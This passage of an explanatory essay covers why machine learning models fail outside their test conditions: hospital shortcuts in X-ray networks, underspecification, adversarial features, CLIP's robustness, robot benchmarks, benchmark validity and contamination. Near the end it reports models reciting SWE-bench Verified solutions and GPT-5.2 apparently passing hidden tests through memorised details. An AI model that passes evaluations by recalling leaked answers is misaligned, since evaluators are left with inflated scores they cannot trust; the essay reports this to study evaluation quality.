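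Mitchell could agree with all of this, since she also thinks that programs rely on shallow features, but she explains that reliance differently. In the statistical view, the star and moon network learned correctly from data that did not make the task clear. As with the braking distances, the missing assumption can come from earlier knowledge or from the designer.

### Ink on skin and hospitals in X-rays

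A doctor who suspects that a mole is cancerous may mark the skin around it with surgical ink before someone photographs it. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) discusses a study by Winkler and colleagues of a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied strongly on these marks. The ink was informative because the doctor may have known things that the photograph doesn't show, so a model with the best possible test score would have to use it. But the marks would be missing when the model was used as intended, to help the doctor decide. The first Epic Sepsis Model had the same problem with antibiotic orders.

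Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied a less visible cue. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the clinical centre of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share of X-rays labelled positive for pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Part of the difference arose because an X-ray at Mount Sinai counted as positive even if the radiologist had only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

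A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUROC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places and 0.815 in Indiana. Much of the higher figure could have come from recognising the hospital. If a program ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one and ignores everything else, then

AUROC = ½ + ½ × (a − b),

where a is the share of X-rays with pneumonia that come from Mount Sinai, and b is the share of those without pneumonia that do. In the test data, a was about 92% and b about 20%, which gives 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861.

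A separate network trained to identify the hospital did so correctly for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from both Mount Sinai and NIH. It used, among other things, a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. Covering the token would not have solved the problem, because when the team divided NIH pictures into 49 regions, on average 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

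A network can recognise a hospital, but this doesn't prove that the pneumonia network did. To find out, Zech and colleagues built five training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. Each set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC at the same two hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
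|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.85 | 0.68 |

When the hospital did not help predict pneumonia, the gap between the familiar test score and the Indiana score almost disappeared. When it did, only the familiar test score rose. This is strong evidence for the statistical explanation, because the team created and removed the gap by changing only the accidental cue.

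It is less clear how much the shortcut harmed the network. Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so the decline from 0.73 to 0.64 could be due to chance. In the original experiment, the network trained on both hospitals reached 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone, about the same as networks trained at one hospital (0.802 and 0.750). In Indiana, it did no worse than those networks and possibly better. The cue had mainly inflated the test score, so a hospital that relied on the 0.931 figure would have expected too much of the network.

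A test at another hospital reveals a shortcut only if the shortcut fails there. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, which shows up on X-rays, so a network may learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. Zech and colleagues point out that such a model might do well at every hospital and still miss collapsed lungs in emergency department patients who have no tube yet.

### Rules that tie on the test

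In the cow example, any program trained to get the best test score will use the background, so retraining it would produce the same fault. D'Amour and colleagues describe a different problem they call underspecification, which arises when the training procedure could return many different models with about the same test score. Nothing in the procedure then favors a model that also works elsewhere.

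One of their examples is a simple model of an epidemic, with a transmission rate β and an average infectious period of D days. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, and the case numbers reveal only this difference. The following two sets of invented values fit the early data equally well:

β = 0.5, D = 5: growth rate 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 per day

β = 0.4, D = 10: growth rate 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 per day.

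But at the peak, 23% of the population is infected in the first case and 40% in the second. Epidemiologists could not tell which is right from more counts from the first weeks. They need other information, such as how long patients remain infectious.

To look for the same problem in neural networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of the image model ResNet-50 that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. The copies scored almost the same on the standard ImageNet test, averaging 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's accuracy on the standard test did little to predict its accuracy on the pixelated pictures.

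A larger model, first trained on 300 million images, was more accurate on both tests, but its accuracy still varied more on pictures with altered contrast. The standard deviation was 1.9 points on those pictures and 0.1 points on ordinary ones.

The copies differed most on artificially damaged images. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, the ResNet-50 copies varied by only 0.2 points. This helps explain how the result fits with the straight lines that Miller and colleagues found. Those lines compare models whose standard accuracies are far apart, and the effect of the seed is often too small to see next to such differences.

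The evidence from medicine is weaker but supports the same conclusion. Ten copies of a model for diabetic eye disease differed more on pictures from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test, and the small number of pictures did not easily explain this. Ten copies of a model for skin conditions also seemed to differ in their performance on certain skin types. Chance could account for the differences on most skin types, and D'Amour and colleagues call the results exploratory.

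They also trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to work out which person a pronoun refers to. All were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate on the standard test. They then measured how strongly each version linked "she" to professions with many women, in sentences where the grammar already settled the answer. The correlation with actual employment figures ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the versions. The training data made this shortcut available, but the random seed affected how much each version relied on it.

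In the cow example, a developer who wants a program that works in the zoo has to accept a score five points lower on the held-out test. But when several models tie, a developer can choose the one that does best under changed conditions without losing ordinary accuracy. This requires testing for the change expected in use, since a model that handles blur well may be no better than the others with a new camera.

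### Patterns people do not perceive

Some adversarial examples are photographs altered so slightly that people hardly notice the changes. Mitchell sees the errors that models make on them as a sign that the models lack meaning. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue instead that the models use patterns that do predict the category but that people do not perceive.

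They altered the CIFAR-10 training photographs in this way and labelled each one with the wrong category that a model assigned to it after the alteration. To a person, the photographs just looked mislabelled. A new model trained only on these photographs classified 63.3% of unaltered test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. The tiny alterations must therefore have contained information that also helps classify unaltered photographs.

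Some visible features might still have matched the new labels by accident. In a second version, Ilyas and colleagues therefore gave all pictures of one class the same wrong label, for example by labelling every dog as a cat. A model that relied on visible features would now give wrong answers, but the new model still got 43.7% right.

If this explanation is correct, a model can make an error that no person would make while using a real regularity in the data. The result undermines the inference that a model has learned badly because it makes strange errors. It doesn't refute Mitchell, because a model that identifies dogs by a pattern people can't see doesn't have the human concept of a dog. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that developers must build human preferences into training if models are to use the same features people do.

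Other researchers doubt that this explains all such errors. Ilyas and colleagues themselves mention that Preetum Nakkiran constructed altered images that do not exploit useful patterns. *On the Computational Entanglement of Distant Features in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023) reports later findings that the invisible patterns help a model trained on labels but work poorly when it learns without labels or moves to a new task. This suggests that the patterns carry less information about the objects than their success on one test implies. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes another cause, which is that networks store more features than they have room to keep apart.

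*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, describes experiments in which people guessed which label a computer had given to an altered image. For most of the images, they guessed correctly far more often than they would by chance. People can therefore see something in many of these images that points to the computer's label. But they can guess the label without making the same mistake, just as someone can see why a cloud might pass for a dog without believing that it is one. To find out whether the alterations sway people's own judgement, an experimenter has to ask them what they see.

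### Training against shortcuts

If accidental patterns cause the failures, developers should make those patterns less useful in training. The most direct way is to change the data, for instance by adding photographs of cows on sand. Developers can also randomly crop or recolour existing pictures so that the model cannot rely on the features these changes remove.

Other methods use the existing photographs. In the cow example, 5% of them show an animal on the unusual background. Counting each of these 19 times means the background predicts the animal correctly only half the time, so it no longer helps. A related method, group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), trains the model to do as well as possible on the group where it does worst. It favours a program that uses shape and gets 90% of both groups right over one that uses the background and gets all the usual photographs right but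 all the unusual ones wrong.

Both approaches require someone to have recorded the background of each training photograph. According to *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a method called JTT avoids this by first training an ordinary model and then giving more weight to the examples that model got wrong. In the cow example, these would be the unusual photographs. In real data, they may also include mislabeled photographs, and the method would give those more weight too.

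Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) uses data from several environments and penalises relations that differ between them. Suppose the background predicts the correct label 99% of the time in one country and 91% in another, while shape does so 90% of the time in both. The best weight for the background is then 4.6 in the first country and 2.3 in the second, but the best weight for shape is 2.2 in both, so IRM favours shape. If the background were right 95% of the time in both countries, IRM could not identify it as accidental.

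### How well the methods work

Published comparisons often favoured such methods, but researchers had used different networks and settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ordinary training with eight specialised methods under equal conditions. It used seven collections of pictures, each divided into domains such as photographs, cartoons and sketches, and always tested on a domain left out of training. The study involved training 45,900 networks.

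No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average. When the team chose each method's settings using only data from the training domains, ordinary training reached 67.0% accuracy, the best specialised method 67.2%, IRM 66.0% and group DRO 65.5%. With a larger network, randomly altered pictures and careful tuning, ordinary training beat the best results published until then.

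The results on one collection, Colored MNIST, suggest a reason. As in the cow example, the colour of its handwritten digits predicts the label better in some domains than in others. With settings chosen on the training domains, all the methods scored about 52%. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings using data from the test domain, IRM reached 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. IRM could reduce reliance on colour, but the settings that achieved this could not be identified from the training domains. In practice, a developer has no labelled data from future conditions to use in choosing settings.

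Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not claim that specialised methods can never help. They also question whether some of the tests are sensible, since nobody knows how well a network trained only on photographs could possibly recognise cartoons. Someone who needed to classify cartoons would do better to label a few and train on those.

The methods look more useful when developers know the shortcut. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) compared several of them on three medical data sets. On test data with the original distribution, they improved on ordinary training by only 1 to 3 percentage points. On test data where a classifier relying on the shortcut would fail badly, the gains ranged from 3% to about 10%. Rebalancing the training data accounted for much of this improvement. The study also combined rebalancing with methods that separate the shortcut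 from the medical information inside the network, but only one combination did better than rebalancing alone.

This fits the earlier comparison, because removing a known cue is easier than protecting a model against every possible change. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) adds that the methods differ in their assumptions and in the labels and computing power they need, which makes them hard to compare fairly. For example, a hospital can use some methods only if it has recorded which scanner took each picture.

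Often nobody knows which cue to record. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) proposes a correction for traces of the camera in vision encoders, the networks that turn pictures into numbers for other programs to use. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without a single error. Zech and colleagues had to look through the pictures by hand to discover that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers and that one type of machine stored its pictures with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards, so even a model built for that one hospital could have used the type of machine as a shortcut to predict pneumonia.

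## The view that broader data and larger models close the gap

Developers cannot rebalance training data to remove a shortcut they don't know about, but broader data may weaken it anyway. In the cow example, the background outweighed the animal's shape because the background was right 95% of the time and shape only 90%. If the developers add photographs from many more countries and farms, and the background is then right only 70% of the time, its weight falls from 2.94 to ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85, well below shape's weight of 2.20.

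Shape now determines the answer whenever shape and background disagree, and the program scores 90% both on the held-out test and in the zoo. Nobody had to identify the background as the problem. A million more photographs from the original farms would not have helped, because the background would still have indicated the right answer 95% of the time.

On this view, AI systems are brittle because their training data are narrow, and few conditions would be unfamiliar to a model trained on broad enough data. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced the image model CLIP, points out that most studies of robustness had tested only models trained on ImageNet, and asks how much of the failure is due to deep learning and how much to ImageNet. OpenAI, the American company that developed CLIP, compares a model trained for one benchmark to a student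 who has studied only the questions from past exams (OpenAI's *CLIP*).

### Sutskever's two statements

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, makes a similar argument about text. Grammar alone is sometimes enough to predict the next word, but other predictions depend on facts. If someone in a story pushes a glass off a table, a good model gives high probability to words about falling and breaking. A model that keeps improving on all kinds of text should therefore come to represent more and more of what the texts describe. In a 2023 interview, which Mitchell quotes in The Yale Review, Sutskever said that such a network is "learning a world model", including people's hopes and motivations.

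The weak step in this argument is inferring from good predictions that a system's internal model will also work in new situations. Underspecification can occur here too, since several internal models may predict the existing text about equally well. Broader text rules out more of them, but training may still produce one that is wrong about situations nobody has written about.

In autumn 2025 Sutskever said that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called the problem very fundamental. This is consistent with his earlier statement, because a model can represent a great deal about the world and still need far more examples than a person to learn something new. But it suggests that he no longer expects more data of the same kind to be enough.

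### CLIP and a classifier of equal accuracy

The strongest evidence for the value of broad data comes from CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pictures from the internet and the text that accompanied them. During training, CLIP had to find the matching text for each picture among 32,768 candidates. It converts pictures and texts into lists of numbers, and training makes these lists more similar for matching pairs and less similar for other pairs.

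To classify a picture, a user writes a short text for each category, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP assigns the picture to the category whose text is most similar to it. This is called zero-shot classification because it requires no labelled examples from the benchmark.

OpenAI's researchers compared the best CLIP model with ResNet-101, a standard network trained on ImageNet that has the same ImageNet accuracy:

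| Test set | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| New ImageNet test set (ImageNetV2) | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| Sketches (ImageNet-Sketch) | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| Unusual positions and backgrounds (ObjectNet) | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| Art and other renditions (ImageNet-R) | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| Photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong (ImageNet-A) | 2.7% | 77.1% |

Since the two models are equally accurate on ImageNet, the differences in the other rows are differences in effective robustness. The last row exaggerates CLIP's advantage, because that test consists of images that a network closely related to ResNet-101 got wrong. ImageNet-R has only 200 categories, so CLIP's 88.9% does not mean that it recognises art better than photographs. Even without these two rows, the gains are large, whereas most of the special measures that Taori and colleagues tested had brought little or no gain.

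CLIP does worse on other tests. It recognised only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, compared with 99.75% for people, and did little better than guessing when it had to count objects or judge the distance to the nearest car. OpenAI acknowledges that CLIP generalises poorly to images its training data did not cover. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP was more robust than standard models to natural changes, but generally not to the other changes in the benchmark.

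An experiment on identifying pet breeds fits Sutskever's second statement. Five people sorted pictures of cats and dogs into 37 breeds, getting 54% right without examples and 76% right after seeing one picture of each breed. CLIP got 93.5% right without labelled examples. But on ImageNet, a classifier built on CLIP's features needed 16 labelled pictures per category to match CLIP's zero-shot accuracy. The comparison slightly favours people, because they could use all their earlier knowledge, while the classifier could not use what CLIP had learned about the category names. Still, although CLIP was far better at identifying breeds, the people learned much more from a single example.

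### What made CLIP more robust

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways, so its success alone doesn't show that broad data were the cause. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible causes: the number of training images, the kind of images, the use of language in training, the wording of the category texts, and the training objective of matching images with texts.

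To isolate the effect of language, researchers found the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training pictures. They trained one model to match these pictures with their texts, as CLIP does, and another to predict the pictures' usual category labels. Both models followed the same trend under changed conditions, and neither was nearly as robust as CLIP.

They then did the reverse, removing most of the language but keeping a varied set of about 15 million Flickr images. They trained one network on the images and their captions, using CLIP's method. They trained another mainly on the images alone, and then on category labels that a simple word search of the captions found for about 11% of the images.

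| Training on the Flickr pictures | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy under changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures and captions, as in CLIP | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Pictures, then labels from a word search | 35.7% | 18.8% |

Both were more robust than ImageNet models of similar accuracy. Other experiments ruled out the training objective and the wording of the category texts as causes. Some wordings raised effective robustness, but only by making the model less accurate, and mixing in random guesses had the same effect. Fang and colleagues conclude that language helped only indirectly, by making it possible to train on varied pictures that nobody had labelled.

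The number of images was not the cause either. As Taori, Miller and their colleagues had found, more data of the same kind moves a model along the trend but not above it. Fang and colleagues add that, according to CLIP's developers, the model's size and design did not affect its robustness. Larger models and larger data sets can raise accuracy under changed conditions because they raise accuracy in general, but only different data increased a model's effective robustness.

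*Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) notes that the models in these experiments were much less accurate than CLIP, and that it is uncertain whether the result holds at higher accuracy. It also describes the cause of CLIP's robustness as an open question. The experiments show that the choice of images affects robustness, but not which property of the images is responsible. Fang and colleagues attribute the gain to diversity, but the Flickr collection may also have contained more pictures like those in the tests.

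### Learning a general ability or covering more cases

Broad data could make a model robust in two ways. The model might learn a general ability that also works on kinds of pictures missing from its training data. Or the training data might include sketches, art and odd camera angles, so the test conditions are no longer new.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) examined this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* They used LAION-400M, a public collection of pictures and captions, because OpenAI's data are not public. LAION-400M contained near copies of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images, while the ImageNet training data contained near copies of only 0.04%. A CLIP model trained on LAION was 35% accurate on sketches with no close counterpart in its training data and up to 69% accurate on those with a copy there. Similarity doesn't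 measure how common a subject is in the training data, since a single copy is enough to make a rare subject count as familiar. The copies also may not explain the higher accuracy, because the sketches people copy may often be easy to recognise.

The team therefore removed the most similar pictures and retrained the model. They started with about 201 million pictures, half of LAION-400M plus the ImageNet training set. For each sketch in the test, they deleted every LAION picture that was more similar to it than the closest ImageNet picture was. This removed 8.3 million pictures, and accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. A model trained only on ImageNet with the same accuracy on the standard test would be expected to reach about 14% on the sketches. The deleted pictures accounted for about 5 points of CLIP's 36-point advantage, or 15%.

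The remaining data still contained many sketches, so this is weaker evidence of a general ability than it looks. If the test had a sketch of a dog, the method deleted similar sketches of dogs and left sketches of cats and chairs. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), by much of the same team, went further and removed the whole style. The team labelled 19,000 LAION pictures by hand as photographs, renditions (such as drawings and paintings) or unclear cases, and used most of them to train programs that sorted the rest. At least 6.4% of the pictures left by the 2023 method, or about 12 million, were renditions.

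They then trained CLIP on 57 million pictures, almost all of them photographs. It did markedly worse on renditions, and the team concluded that web-scale data merely create an illusion of generalisation to new domains. The new training set was smaller than the original, but a smaller sample of the same kind of data should not reduce effective robustness. But the strict filter also discarded many photographs and unclear pictures, so the two sets differed in more than the share of renditions.

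The two experiments are compatible. A model that has seen photographs of dogs and drawings of other things may recognise a drawing of a dog by combining what it learned from each. The 2023 study does not settle whether CLIP does this. Doing so would require more than recalling similar pictures, but it would not prepare a model for a style missing from its training data.

Two other results suggest that coverage matters a great deal. Nguyen and colleagues, cited in the 2023 study, trained models on mixtures of data from different sources. On a given test, a model trained on a mixture was more robust than one trained on the weaker source but less robust than one trained on the stronger. If models gained a general ability from variety itself, we would expect at least some mixtures to do better than either source alone. The 2023 team also found that CLIP did about as well when trained on 100 million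 pictures, chosen for their similarity to six ImageNet-based tests, as on the full 200 million. Much of the variety in the remaining pictures therefore did not help on those tests.

### Losses that an average can hide

A model's average score across many tests can hide losses on some of them. OpenAI's researchers used ImageNet's training pictures to fit a classifier to CLIP's features. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 percentage points, a gain that had previously taken the field about three years, while average accuracy fell slightly on seven test sets whose images differed from ImageNet's. That average combined a gain of 5.8 points on ImageNetV2, which was built in much the same way as ImageNet, with losses of 4.7 points on renditions, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 2.8 on sketches.

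The researchers could see these losses because the pictures came in separate test sets. Similar losses can go unnoticed within a single test set. In an invented example, 80% of the pictures in a test of changed conditions show animals on their usual background and 20% show them on an unusual one.

| Model | Standard accuracy | Usual background | Unusual background | Average under changed conditions |
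|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 85% | 80% | 60% | 76% |
| New | 92% | 90% | 40% | 80% |

The new model is more accurate on the standard test and on average under changed conditions, so a plot of the two accuracies would show them rising together. But on pictures with unusual backgrounds, accuracy falls as standard accuracy rises. The plot therefore doesn't show that every group benefits, and testers can find the exceptions only by dividing the data by the right feature.

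Further training on narrow data can reduce the benefit of broad data, but does not always remove it. CLIP's developers found that the model's advantage in effective robustness almost disappeared after they fitted its classifier to all of ImageNet. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports that later, openly available CLIP models also became less robust when researchers trained them further on ImageNet, but kept a significant part of their advantage.

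### Large robot models

Many recent programs for controlling robot arms build on large models and large collections of robot demonstrations, so they can be used to test whether broad training carries over to action. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tested 17 such programs on simulated tasks such as putting a can of soup in a basket. It changed the tasks in 22 ways before the robot started, such as moving the camera, and in 20 ways while the robot was working, such as moving the target. Human reviewers checked that each changed task was still possible.

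The programs' success rates on the unchanged tasks ranged from 63.8% to 98.5%. All the programs did much worse after changes, with an average loss of 26.5 percentage points when the change came during the task. Some examples:

| Program | No change | Change before the start | Change during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 68.7% | 81.8% |
| FastWAM | 97.8% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 76.9% |
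| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 58.9% | 64.6% |
| π0.5 | 93.3% | 66.7% | 73.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT+ | 92.1% | 59.2% | 63.8% |

OpenVLA-OFT+ is OpenVLA-OFT with extra training on data from LIBERO-Plus, another benchmark of changed conditions. Its success rates under the new changes are almost the same as those of the original. In this case, training on one collection of changes did not give the model a general ability to handle others.

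The programs seemed most robust to rewording, and most succeeded on more than 85% of tasks with a reworded instruction. But the benchmark's developers also noticed that some high-scoring programs made nearly the same movements when the instruction was a string of meaningless symbols. If a program ignores its instructions, rewording them would not lower its score. The developers cautioned that such cases alone do not prove memorisation.

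The paper's training experiment gives more support to the broad-data view. π0.5 received additional training on eight tasks with five kinds of change, using ten demonstrations per task, and was then tested on other tasks with the same kinds of change.

| Kind of change | Success before extra training | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the object | 61.9% | 68.8% |
| Position of the receiving container or surface | 71.0% | 73.2% |
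| Obstacle in the path | 19.8% | 96.3% |
| Camera calibration | 8.1% | 20.8% |
| State of the robot | 78.7% | 91.7% |
| Average | 47.9% | 70.1% |

The robot learned something it could use on new tasks, so it did not just memorise the demonstrations. However, obstacles account for about 15 of the 22 points of average improvement, and camera changes remained a serious problem. Another program, Cosmos Policy, succeeded 57.1% of the time with camera changes without this extra training, so success doesn't depend only on the demonstrations. Training and testing used the same kinds of change, so the experiment doesn't show whether the robot would cope better with a new kind.

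Combined changes are even harder than single ones. π0.5 succeeded 70.0% of the time with one particular change to the task conditions, and 92.5% of the time with one particular change to the surroundings. If each change caused only the failures it causes alone, the two together would cause at most 30.0% + 7.5% = 37.5% failures, so π0.5 would succeed at least 62.5% of the time. With both changes, its measured success rate was 12.5%.

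This figure needs some caution, because all five programs the developers tested with this combination scored between 9% and 13%. A program that succeeded on only one of the test's eight tasks would score 12.5%. The combination may have made most of the tasks extremely hard or impossible, and the human review the paper describes covered the 1,648 versions with single changes.

### Rare situations

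For many uses, it does not matter whether a model has learned a general ability or has seen similar cases. A hospital with a common type of scanner gets the same benefit either way. If a robot has to work around obstacles, the developers can demonstrate the task with obstacles present and test the result. Broad training data can solve such problems as long as the data cover the conditions of use and those conditions do not change much.

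Full coverage in training data is hard to achieve because changes can occur together. The 42 kinds of change in LIBERO-Pro2.0 can form up to 861 pairs and 11,480 groups of three. Developers can't collect demonstrations for all of them, so a robot must be able to combine what it has learned about each change separately.

Rare situations are a problem even in very large data sets. Suppose, with invented figures, that a car can meet 10,000 different unusual situations, each once in a billion miles on average. The probability that a particular one is missing from n miles of training data is about

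e^(−n/1,000,000,000).

Training data from 50 million miles of driving would contain only about one in twenty of the unusual situations. Yet the car would meet some unusual situation every 100,000 miles on average. A fleet that drives a million miles a day would meet about ten a day, nearly all of them absent from its training data.

A model with a general ability might handle most of these situations, while one that depends on similar examples would often fail. Developers can stage or simulate only the rare situations they think of. For the rest, they can program the car to stop and ask for help, although the stopped cars held up traffic in San Francisco's power cut.

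## The view that the tests are at fault

Calling a failure in use a failure to generalise assumes that the test demonstrated an ability. Some researchers doubt this. They think people often wrongly infer a broader ability than the test showed. The X-ray network that Zech and colleagues trained on images from two hospitals fits this description. Its test score was inflated, so it had less skill to begin with than the score suggested, and it did not lose much of that skill on images from Indiana.

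A decision based on a score can depend on several weak inferences. Mukundan and colleagues describe a hiring program that accurately predicts how long employees stay in a job. When it predicts a short stay for an applicant, an employer concludes that she lacks diligence and rejects her. The employer has applied a pattern found in other people to this applicant, inferred a character trait from it, and treated the trait as a reason for rejection. The program's accuracy doesn't justify any of these steps on its own. A short stay, for example, may result from poor working conditions or a better offer rather than a lack of diligence.

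### Construct validity and a test of school mathematics

Construct validity is how well a test measures the general ability it is supposed to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers needed a way to judge tests of traits, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) illustrates the difference between a score and an ability with a program that solves mazes. Adding easy mazes to the test raises the percentage the program solves but not the size of the largest maze it can reliably solve, so that size is a better measure of the program's ability.

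*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines GSM8K, a widely used benchmark from 2021. Its creators wanted to measure the informal reasoning of language models, particularly mathematical reasoning in several steps. The benchmark consists of grade-school word problems that need only basic arithmetic. Annotators wrote the problems from scratch, using varied prompts, and other people checked them. The score is the share of problems for which the model's final answer exactly matches the correct one.

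This score leaves out how the model got its answer. GSM8K's creators said that the difficulty comes from both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, but a single percentage doesn't separate the two. Arithmetic also affects the result. Suppose a problem takes four calculations, and a model always chooses the right ones but carries out each correctly only 97% of the time. It will solve

0.97⁴ = 89%

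of such problems. A model that calculates perfectly but misunderstands 11% of the problems gets the same score, although only the other model would benefit from a calculator. GSM8K's creators did give their own model a calculator, but Bean and colleagues would have made this part of the benchmark, so that scores don't depend on each developer's set-up.

The benchmark also doesn't repeat problems in different wordings, so a high score doesn't rule out mistakes like those the smaller kiwis caused. And the score doesn't show how well a model reasons about anything other than school mathematics. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of grade-school maths problems, but they question using the score as a measure of logical reasoning.

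### A review of 445 benchmarks

GSM8K is better documented than many benchmarks. Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and found 2,189 that mentioned benchmarks and language models in the title or abstract. A language model narrowed these to 522. A team of 29 experts read those papers, kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered 21 questions about each.

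| What the reviewers found | Share |
|---|---|
| The paper defines the ability it wants to measure | 78.2% |
| Definitions given that other researchers would contest | 47.8% |
| Benchmarks that use complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Benchmarks built only from readily available data | 12.3% |
| Papers with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Papers with evidence that the benchmark is valid | 53.4% |

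Readily available data can be unsuitable in ways that are easy to miss. Some benchmarks reuse questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its question writers chose numbers that are easy to work with, so a good result doesn't predict how a model will do with large numbers. The lack of statistical analysis matters when models have similar scores. On a benchmark with 500 items, a score near 80% has a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points, so a lead of two points may be luck.

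The review has weaknesses too. Only 46 of the papers had two independent reviewers, and their agreement was moderate (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. A missing justification is a fault in the paper, but it doesn't prove that the scores mislead anyone.

### Test items in the training data

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It can create an apparent robustness gap even if nothing about the task has changed. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 30% of the items and can solve 60% of the others. Its score is

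0.30 × 100% + 0.70 × 60% = 72%.

A model might score 72% on a test but only 60% on new items of the same kind. If its ability to solve such problems was 60% all along, the 12-point drop is not a failure to generalise.

A developer can search its own training data for test items, but outsiders usually can't. Benchmark creators can add a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, to their files. Developers can use it to filter the files out of their training data, and a model that reproduces the string was probably trained on them. Researchers can also write new items and see whether scores drop. Scores on new problems resembling GSM8K were significantly lower, and Bean and colleagues think contamination is the likely reason. But new items can also be harder than the originals, as the new ImageNet photographs were.

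Another method is to try to make the model recite the test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports such an attempt. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from open-source Python projects. The model receives a bug report and the code from before a programmer fixed the bug, and has to write its own fix. It succeeds if the fixed program passes tests that the model can't see.

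For each problem, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the description, the original repair and the tests, and let it question OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns. Another model judged how much each answer revealed beyond what was in the question. OpenAI also checked for cases in which GPT-5 had itself leaked the solution, and people reviewed the strongest examples. Each of the three models could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini did so when given only the problem's identification number.

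This is convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the problems, since nobody could guess the exact details of a repair from an identification number. It doesn't show how much the scores rose, because OpenAI did not publish the share of problems affected or the number of points gained, and a model may recite a repair that it could also have worked out. More direct evidence comes from 31 problems that GPT-5.2 solved although OpenAI had judged them almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the description didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that a later version of the software had introduced a setting with that name.

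### Defective items

Those 31 problems were almost impossible because of faults in the benchmark. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* described the original SWE-bench as a measure of the ability to solve real software issues. OpenAI made the Verified version by having three experts independently review each of 1,699 problems, then keeping 500. In 2026, it audited 138 of these problems (27.6%) that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious defects in 59.4% of them.

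In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests accepted only one way of writing the repair. For one problem, the tests required a function named "get_annotation", a name that was not in the description, so many correct repairs failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that were not in the description. One description covered a single fault, but the tests covered three because the original programmer had repaired all three at once.

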